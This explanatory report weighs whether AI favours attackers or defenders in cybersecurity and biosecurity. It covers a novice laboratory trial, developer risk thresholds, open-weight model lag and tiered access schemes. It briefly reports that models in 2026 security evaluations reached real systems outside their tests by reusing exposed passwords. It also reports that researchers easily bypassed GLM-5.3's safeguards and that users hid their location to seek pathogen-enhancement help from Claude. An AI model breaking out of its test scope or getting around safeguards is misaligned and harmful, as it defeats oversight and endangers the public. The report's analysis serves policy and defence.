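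Several explanations fit these facts, and they have very different implications. Defenders may have repaired the most useful flaws first. Attackers may not yet have had models as capable as Mythos, in which case attacks will increase once they do. Some attacks may have succeeded unnoticed, particularly those by spies, who try to stay hidden.

Attackers may also have little need for new flaws. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. If stolen passwords still work, a criminal has no reason to pay for a long search through source code. Finding flaws faster would then change the number of attacks very little at first, and better patching would prevent fewer attacks than the attention it gets suggests.

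GAO concluded in November that AI has increased the reach and impact of familiar attacks by making fraudulent messages more convincing and increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Its summary cites individual incidents and does not estimate how much the overall rate of attacks has changed. GAO also notes that specialists have no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Without such criteria or a reliable count of attempted and successful attacks, a moderate shift in attackers' favour could continue for some time before it showed up in the statistics.

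## Biology: why defenders are thought to be behind, and what AI changes

When PHP's maintainers released their patches in October 2026, every website operator could download a copy at almost no cost, and any operator who wasn't ready to install it could take their site offline. With a vaccine, by contrast, each person needs a separate dose, and people can't avoid one another for long while they wait.

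This is one reason why many specialists think defenders are further behind in biology than in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which suggests that offence is "currently favoured" in biosecurity, and add that AI may tilt the balance further. Casey Aveggio and colleagues wrote the study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), for RAND, an American research organisation.

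### Why a pathogen is hard to stop

Aveggio and colleagues identify five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, which Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises as follows.

| Asymmetry | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attacker | A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people must discover, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine |
| Cost | Attacker | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions, year after year |
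| Range of threats | Attacker | The attacker chooses one pathogen, place and time, while defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens and their possible variants |
| Tolerance of failure | Attacker | An attacker can try again, while a single pathogen that slips through could cause a catastrophe |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Governments and companies work openly and have far more money, while attackers must hide |

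A score of four to one does not measure the balance, since any one of these factors could outweigh the rest. The cost asymmetry may also be smaller than it looks, because most attempts to make a pathogen may fail. Suppose that an attempt costs $500,000 and the defences against the pathogen cost $5 billion, a ratio of 1:10,000. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be $50 million and the ratio would be 1:100, which still heavily favours offence.

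Accounts of the attacker's advantage somewhat overstate both the range of threats and the difference in how much failure each side can tolerate. Most known human pathogens do not spread easily enough between people to cause a pandemic. An attacker who fails may not get another try, because the failure can injure them or alert a supplier or the police. Health authorities can sometimes contain an outbreak they failed to prevent.

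Speed is the most convincing of the five reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, centres his argument on it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI to do a great deal for medicine but thinks hopes for biological defence should be limited. Detection, vaccination and treatment require organisers to reach huge numbers of people, and unless they are extremely fast, the pathogen will have done much of the damage first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that many viruses still have no cure. The problem is worse because an unfamiliar virus might infect almost anybody, whereas the PHP flaws threatened only machines that ran PHP.

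The table shows how much speed matters. It starts with 100 infections and assumes that they double at a steady rate, ignoring immunity and changes in people's behaviour.

| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6,400 | 410,000 | 26 million |
| 10 days | 800 | 6,400 | 51,000 |
| 15 days | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

At the fastest rate of spread, infections double every five days, so if a vaccine is a month late, there are 64 times as many infections by the time it arrives. If other measures stretch the doubling time to fifteen days, that growth takes three months instead of one. Slowing the spread therefore gives defenders more time to deliver a vaccine.

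Attackers also have slow work to do. They must find materials, learn techniques and repeat failed steps, which could take longer than designing a vaccine. But they do this before the release, with no deadline, while most of the defenders' slow work starts afterwards, as infections multiply. This difference in timing seems to be the most durable part of the attackers' advantage. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to test it on people and factories would still have to produce it. Defenders can escape the problem only by doing more of their slow work in advance, for instance by installing protection that does not depend on the pathogen.

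Amodei accepts that future technology could shift the balance towards defence. He is more hopeful about software than about biology, because he thinks software defenders could keep up with AI-assisted attackers if they invested properly.

### What holds attackers back

Biological attacks are rare, which needs explaining if they are so cheap and so hard to stop. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answers that few people have both the motive and the expertise. Amodei notes that even the skilled people behind the best-known chemical and biological attacks did not use a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability.

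Materials are another obstacle. Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that even with AI, nobody will be able to manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. But the supply chain protects people only if sellers check their customers. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a historical pandemic virus. Attackers will still need materials, but how hard these are to get depends largely on rules and on whether companies follow them.

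Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that violent people may not be motivated to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack is fairly likely to infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies many of them have. Even with an AI model giving instructions, it might also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. He considers this "very flimsy protection" because some ideologically motivated terrorists have spent years preparing an attack, and motives change. He also worries that advances in biology may make more selective attacks possible, which would weaken the deterrent of harming one's own side.

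Amodei mainly fears that AI will separate ability from self-restraint. He argues that a person now able to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, so ability and the wish to kill may even be negatively correlated. An AI model could give the same ability to someone with none of those things. In Righetti's estimates, by contrast, trained biologists are considerably more willing to attempt an attack than other graduates. Both views rest on few cases because skilled attackers are rare. The disagreement matters for policy because the greatest danger comes from helping novices if Amodei is right, whereas if Righetti is right, a model that helps only specialists could be dangerous even though it adds few possible attackers.

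The obstacles on both sides differ in how much AI could change them.

| Factor | Helps | What kind of limit it is | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between people | Attacker | Physical | Little directly, though it may help authorities notice an outbreak sooner |
| Testing, making and delivering vaccines | Attacker | Physical and organisational | Much faster design, with smaller savings in trials and delivery |
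| Scattered knowledge | Defender | Informational | A great deal, since models can collect and explain it |
| Practical skill | Defender | Partly informational, partly physical | Better advice now, and automated laboratories later |
| Materials and equipment | Defender | Physical and legal | Little of the need itself, but AI may help people evade checks |
| Failures in production | Defender | Physical | Fewer bad designs, though somebody must still make and test each one |
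| Danger to the attacker's own side | Defender | Mostly physical | Little at present |
| Protection that works on any pathogen | Defender | Physical | Little that would help attackers, since a filter catches particles whatever their genes |

AI helps most with obstacles that come from a lack of information, and those mostly hold back attackers. Both sides still face physical limits, but those on defenders matter more once an outbreak has started. This gives some support to the claim that AI gives attackers an advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is, which depends on whether a lack of information is what now stops people from carrying out attacks.

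### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of this is the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well the filters worked.

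Participants received safety training but no instruction in the experiments. They worked alone, using harmless stand-ins, on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference that small. Across all participants, the two groups also did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any individual task. The closest to significance was growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with 79.7% succeeding with AI and 62.5% without.

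The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

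Small gains could in principle add up. Someone who is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks is about 2.7 times as likely to succeed at all three. But in the pooled model's estimate, people with AI were only 1.32 times as likely to complete the three central tasks as people without it, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If that estimate were right, AI would raise a success rate of 6.6% to just under 9%.

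The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than its main result suggests. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

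The study also simplified the problem, which makes its results hard to apply to a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so their success rates probably overstate what novices could do alone. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and received only four hours of training in using AI. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph was an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

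The dropout rate slightly supports Amodei's point about patience. The participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions. But a person acting on a grievance might be more determined.

### Was practical skill the obstacle?

The models in the trial may have supplied facts but not the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. If so, the lack of that knowledge should remain an obstacle for some time, since better text will not improve anyone's manual skill. Two pieces of work from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, cast doubt on this.

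In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with researchers at RAND to reanalyse the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often suggested the wrong materials for one task. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

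Models released in 2026 give more accurate advice, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do today. Novices might still fail, because someone with correct instructions can carry them out badly. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much inaccurate advice and poor execution each contributed to the original result.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, warns against relying on inexperience as a defence. It argues that the simplest route to misuse would require only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells with only the internet to help them, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder, so foundational skills seem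 easier to learn than many people assumed. But combining those skills remains difficult, and only a few novices completed the whole central sequence.

### Tests against experts, and help for skilled users

Models look much stronger in written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, with each expert tested in their own specialism. They also report that by late 2025 the best models approached or exceeded expert performance on several tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

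o3 was one of the models available to the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The same model could therefore beat nearly all the experts at answering questions and still fail to make a novice clearly more likely to finish an experiment. The difference may lie partly in who asks. Experts write test questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts, while a novice may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

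Amodei's estimate of uplift is higher than the trial's. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Bengio and colleagues describe a study from the company that found models helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect. Amodei's estimate and the trial's could both be right, because a model may help people plan much more than it helps them carry out the plan. But a tripling lies outside the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, so it would be wrong to apply Amodei's figure to the whole process.

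The trial provides almost no evidence about skilled users. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and do the practical work, so the obstacles that stopped the novices may hardly apply. A useful answer could save them weeks. Hong and colleagues offer this expertise as a reason why trained researchers have done well with AI assistants while the trial's participants did not.

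Kaelber gives an example from protein design, in which researchers try to create proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022, about one in a thousand designs made with the best methods worked. By 2025, about half did, so the number of trials needed to find a working design fell from roughly a thousand to two. A company with a large budget could manage a thousand trials, but needing only two puts such work within reach of a small team. This helps medical researchers as much as anyone, and Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they produce harms.

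Developers have started to test for this kind of research ability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three evaluations in OpenAI's safety document for its November model:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have read the answers.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and grades accuracy and originality separately.
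- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins.

OpenAI says it uses the second test because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated. It has also published 100 routine tasks in which models must interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers, which are cleaner than the failed experiments and conflicting observations of daily work. These tests are better than factual questions at measuring what a skilled user might gain, but none of them involves a person working at a laboratory bench, so the size of the uplift still has to be inferred.

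Automated laboratories could eventually make the user's practical skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, observes that this lowers barriers to risky work as well as to useful research. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals, and did not test whether novices could do anything dangerous. For now, an attacker would also have to persuade the owners of such a laboratory to let them use it.

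### Where developers draw the line

AI companies lack good measurements of uplift but have still had to decide how to release their models. Most of the leading ones set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one, or when they can no longer rule out that it has. Bengio and colleagues report that three companies did this in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level. OpenAI activated safeguards for two systems as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests of the model set off an early warning.

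A company that says it cannot rule out a danger has not found that the danger exists. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not show that the companies were wrong to act. The largest trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so waiting for a statistically significant result would have been a strange policy.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers existing weapons, which its risk report calls "non-novel", and the higher one covers new weapons. This roughly matches the distinction between helping more people reach a moderate level of ability and helping experts go further than before. For the lower threshold, the report lists safeguards that include automatic filters, monitoring of past conversations, limits on access, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections.

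In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Missing such a jump would be a serious weakness, because the companies designed the thresholds to trigger protections before a dangerous model reaches the public.

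Anthropic's view of the risk from skilled users has changed more than its view of the risk from novices. According to its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, evaluations had shown that its 2025 models were "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards aimed mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The company considers its current models much more capable of complex work, so protecting against novices alone is no longer enough.

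### The five concealed requests

The disclosure mentioned earlier, about scientists who had got round Anthropic's biological safeguards, comes from the same publication. By Kaelber's count, there were five such cases, in which people concealed where they were and sought Claude's help to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Research that leads to a vaccine can look much the same as research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic erred on the side of caution because missing a real attack could have had severe consequences.

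Hiding one's location is a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an honest scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models would also have to do so to use Claude. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" and said that nobody announces a wish to build a weapon and kill everybody.

The cases show that some of the people who seek this kind of help are trained, and their needs differ from those of the novices in the trial. They also show the limits of judging requests one at a time, because a scientific question may not reveal its purpose. Five cases cannot show how common misuse is, especially since Anthropic chose them because they were notable. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own service, which excludes anyone using an open-weight model offline.

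### Viruses designed by AI

A different kind of evidence comes from viruses whose genetic code an AI model has written. Unlike chatbots, which are trained on text, these models are trained on biological data and generate new biological sequences. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a model produced a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time generative AI had designed a complete genome (an organism's full set of genetic instructions). The virus infects bacteria, not people.

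By the autumn of 2026, AI-designed viruses grown in the laboratory were central to a public argument about safety. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that there is still time to build layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become undeniably advanced or somebody uses one effectively. Kaelber also takes the work seriously. He thinks current tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in harmful ways, but he rejects the idea that AI can now invent a virus without starting from a natural one.

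The experiments show that a computer-generated genome can work as a living virus. They greatly weaken the previously reasonable objection that a genome has too many interacting parts for a model to get right.

AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria do not establish that a model could design a pathogen that causes a human pandemic. Scientists can test quickly and safely whether a virus infects bacteria. Success against people would depend on how the virus behaves in a human body, how the immune system responds and how well the virus passes from one person to another. No test in a dish can settle how well it spreads between people. Unlike a software attacker testing an exploit, a biological attacker cannot safely test transmission between people in private. AI can suggest more candidates, but it does not supply that test. This obstacle would weaken considerably if future models could reliably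 predict transmission from a genetic sequence, so that ability is among those that most need watching.

Kaelber concludes that the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and that defences against known viruses should come first. He also doubts that stronger chatbot safeguards would prevent biological threats as well as they might prevent cyberattacks, because the key design tools are more specialised models.

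Biological AI tools have far fewer protections than chatbots do. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 such tools. Another judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that companies already keep many of their tools and data private, so the greater concern is what universities and research institutes publish. Restricting what they publish would slow medical research. Guerra, whom Axios interviewed, instead proposes tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists obtain the data most open to misuse.

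## How long dangerous capabilities stay in few hands

Tiered access of the kind Guerra proposes can slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but it cannot stop other developers from reproducing it. Defenders therefore need to know the length of the adaptation window, which is the time available to build defences between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper calls for adaptation as well as control, meaning work to reduce the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. It uses "resilience" for society's capacity to keep adapting, which is broader than recovering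 from an attack.

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* focuses on how long dangerous capabilities stay in few hands, a period she calls the "adaptation buffer". The essay responds to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks that trying to deny terrorists access indefinitely would fail, and would damage freedom as it grew more invasive.

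### Why a capability spreads

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner concludes that policies can work when aimed at the frontier, but not when aimed at a fixed capability. Export controls on chips may limit how many developers can build the largest computing clusters, but they do little to stop people from obtaining a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, because a given capability requires less and less hardware. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

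She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's buffer can begin earlier than the window defined above, because she counts from when people can clearly forecast a capability. Defenders can therefore gain time if developers delay a capability's wide release or if evaluators get better at predicting it.

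### Measuring the lag

The release of a comparable open-weight model is a convenient marker for the end of the window, since anyone can then rent a server and run it. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier the first publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index limited to cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

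Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares models across several fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 64 days at release |
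| Raschka | General | Ergo, from Amazon | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | 6 to 7 months in October |

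The estimates differ partly because groups measure the lag at different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag at release is the better measure of how long a capability stays in few hands. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. Closed models first passed that score in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the lag at release was between four and five months.

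The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the lag.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on short hacking tasks than on long ones. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and nobody defends the simulated networks. Both lags are shorter than most of the lags it measured in 2025, which ranged from six to ten months.

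The cost of running the models won't hold attackers back for long. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The most informative case is Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic tried to keep its capabilities in few hands by giving it only to the Glasswing partners at first. About five months after the April launch, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos, at 160 against 165. Exclusive access to everything Mythos could do may therefore have lasted somewhat longer than five months. That access also began before April for people inside Anthropic,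 and Raschka notes that private models may have reached each score earlier than public ones.

GLM-5.3 came with safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. Stronger safeguards might not have helped much. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that users can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves.

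### Leaving attack material out of training

If safeguards are so easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

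Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The other five-sixths presumably came from better general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The two models came out just over three months apart, so at the average rate of improvement between them, filtering delayed an attacker by little more than two weeks.

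This calculation may understate what filtering can do. The model's failures doubled, from 9.5% of the test to 19%, and the extra failures could include the tasks most useful to a serious attacker. Moonshot may also have filtered only part of the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer filtered the much larger body of text from which a model first learns.

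Filtering training data may work better in biology than in cyber. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is further from what most users need than exploit writing, which is close to ordinary programming, so a developer could remove more of it without making the product worse. But someone with the weights and the missing material could train the model on it afterwards, and the main uncertainty is how much that would cost.

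One developer's restraint also has limited effect while others do the opposite, because an attacker can choose a model whose developer didn't filter it. Z.ai, for example, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means deciding who can use a powerful model so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A developer can promote low-risk tools to everyone, manage access to riskier ones by checking applicants, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. Those few get access because defenders would otherwise be unprepared for attackers who later steal the model, build their own or download a comparable one.

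It is difficult to choose which defenders should get access to a strong model. A large software maker can use the model safely and protect millions of customers by repairing its own product. A rural hospital badly needs protection but may have nobody able to use the model. One solution is for a trusted operator to keep control of the model, test the hospital's systems with it and give the hospital the results.

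In October 2026, for example, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with another scheme for security professionals and created three tiers of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | A few days |
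| Red Team Access | Organisations only | The above, plus authorised attempts to break into systems | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls | The work with the fewest blocks | Jointly with the US government |

Anthropic tested the different levels of access with simulated multi-stage attacks. The ordinary public version refused at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. The safeguards still block ransomware and attacks that cause physical damage with Red Team Access, but otherwise protection depends on Anthropic choosing the right customers and noticing if one of them, or someone with a stolen password, misuses the model. For now, members must let Anthropic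 keep their data so it can look for misuse.

OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its most capable models for security work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily, letting selected security partners test it for two weeks before releasing the weights to everyone. The two weeks gave those partners some warning, but the release ended the head start that Anthropic had given defenders months earlier. How long such a head start lasts depends on how soon any developer releases a comparable model without restrictions, and more cautious developers cannot extend it alone.

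### Government access before release

The US government has sought early access to top AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

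Thirty days is enough time to test a model and warn a few large operators, but not for thousands of organisations to make repairs. The benefit also depends on whether officials pass on what they learn. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

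The framework also seems to leave out open models, which end the period when only a few actors hold a dangerous capability. So far it covers only certain closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The omission is serious for open models made in the United States, such as Amazon's, because no one can withdraw them after release. It matters less for Chinese models, because the US government could not compel their developers to take part. Testing closed models still helps forecast what open ones will probably be able to do a few months later.

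### Who is left out, and what can leak

An access list favours organisations that know it exists and have staff to apply. Anthropic's broadest tier admits small hospitals and town utilities, which partly addresses this, but a hospital without a security team gains little from a model that finds flaws. Organisations in poorer countries may also lack money for a commercial model, and a foreign power company may not want the US government to review its application.

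Open-weight models help these defenders, who can use them without anyone's permission. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both have a point, since withholding a model protects a hospital that could not have used it but deprives a capable defender outside the list of several months of useful work.

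Secrecy can also fail suddenly if someone steals a model's weights. A careful thief would hide the theft, so defenders could go on believing they had months before others gained the capability. Rivals can copy a model more gradually by training their own on its answers. Toner also raises the possibility that a new technique could make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

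These weaknesses lead some people to give up on withholding models. A July 2026 article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing public and private systems. Toner agrees about the long run but still values a delay of months or years. Her position seems better supported, because Mythos gave selected defenders nearly five months with a capability that attackers could not simply download, even though that advantage was expected to end.

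### Whether the time is long enough

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before it ends. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day. If the maintainers take the usual 90 days to prepare a fix, and the organisations that use the software take the three months that Moody's found typical for exploited flaws, about six months pass before a typical user is safe. The head start for Mythos was shorter. Most searches also finish much later than the first day, and maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported by November.

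Well-staffed companies can work far faster, but publishing a fix can help attackers exploit the flaw it repairs. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that were already public in Firefox's source code but had not yet reached users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Once an open model can do this, every published fix gives attackers a chance to build an attack in the days or weeks before users get the update.

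The end of the window has not been the disaster some predicted. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a month after GLM-5.3's release that little had changed, and that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He largely kept this view after the wave of critical flaws in October, though he said he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly period of adjustment. He points out, for example, that a browser flaw does no harm until a user visits the attacker's website.

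Defenders also keep some advantage after each window closes if they have the newest closed models. When GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index in October, the best closed models had reached 171. A software maker can use the better model to find flaws in its code that attackers' tools still miss. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but it requires defenders to fix what they find every time a new model appears.

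Pandemic defences take much longer to build than any of these windows last. Even with exceptional funding and urgency, the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Rules can also be slow. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for screening of DNA orders, and the White House was still issuing policy on screening in November 2026. A government could buy respirators within a few months if factories had stock to sell, but building new factories and improving ventilation in most public buildings would take years.

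Defenders against biological attacks get some extra time because an attacker with a capable model still has slow laboratory work to do. Getting the model may delay the attacker very little. CAISI found that the overall performance of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in mid-2026 resembled that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. If help with biology has spread at a similar pace, people can already download models as capable in biology as the ones to which three companies added biological safeguards in 2025.

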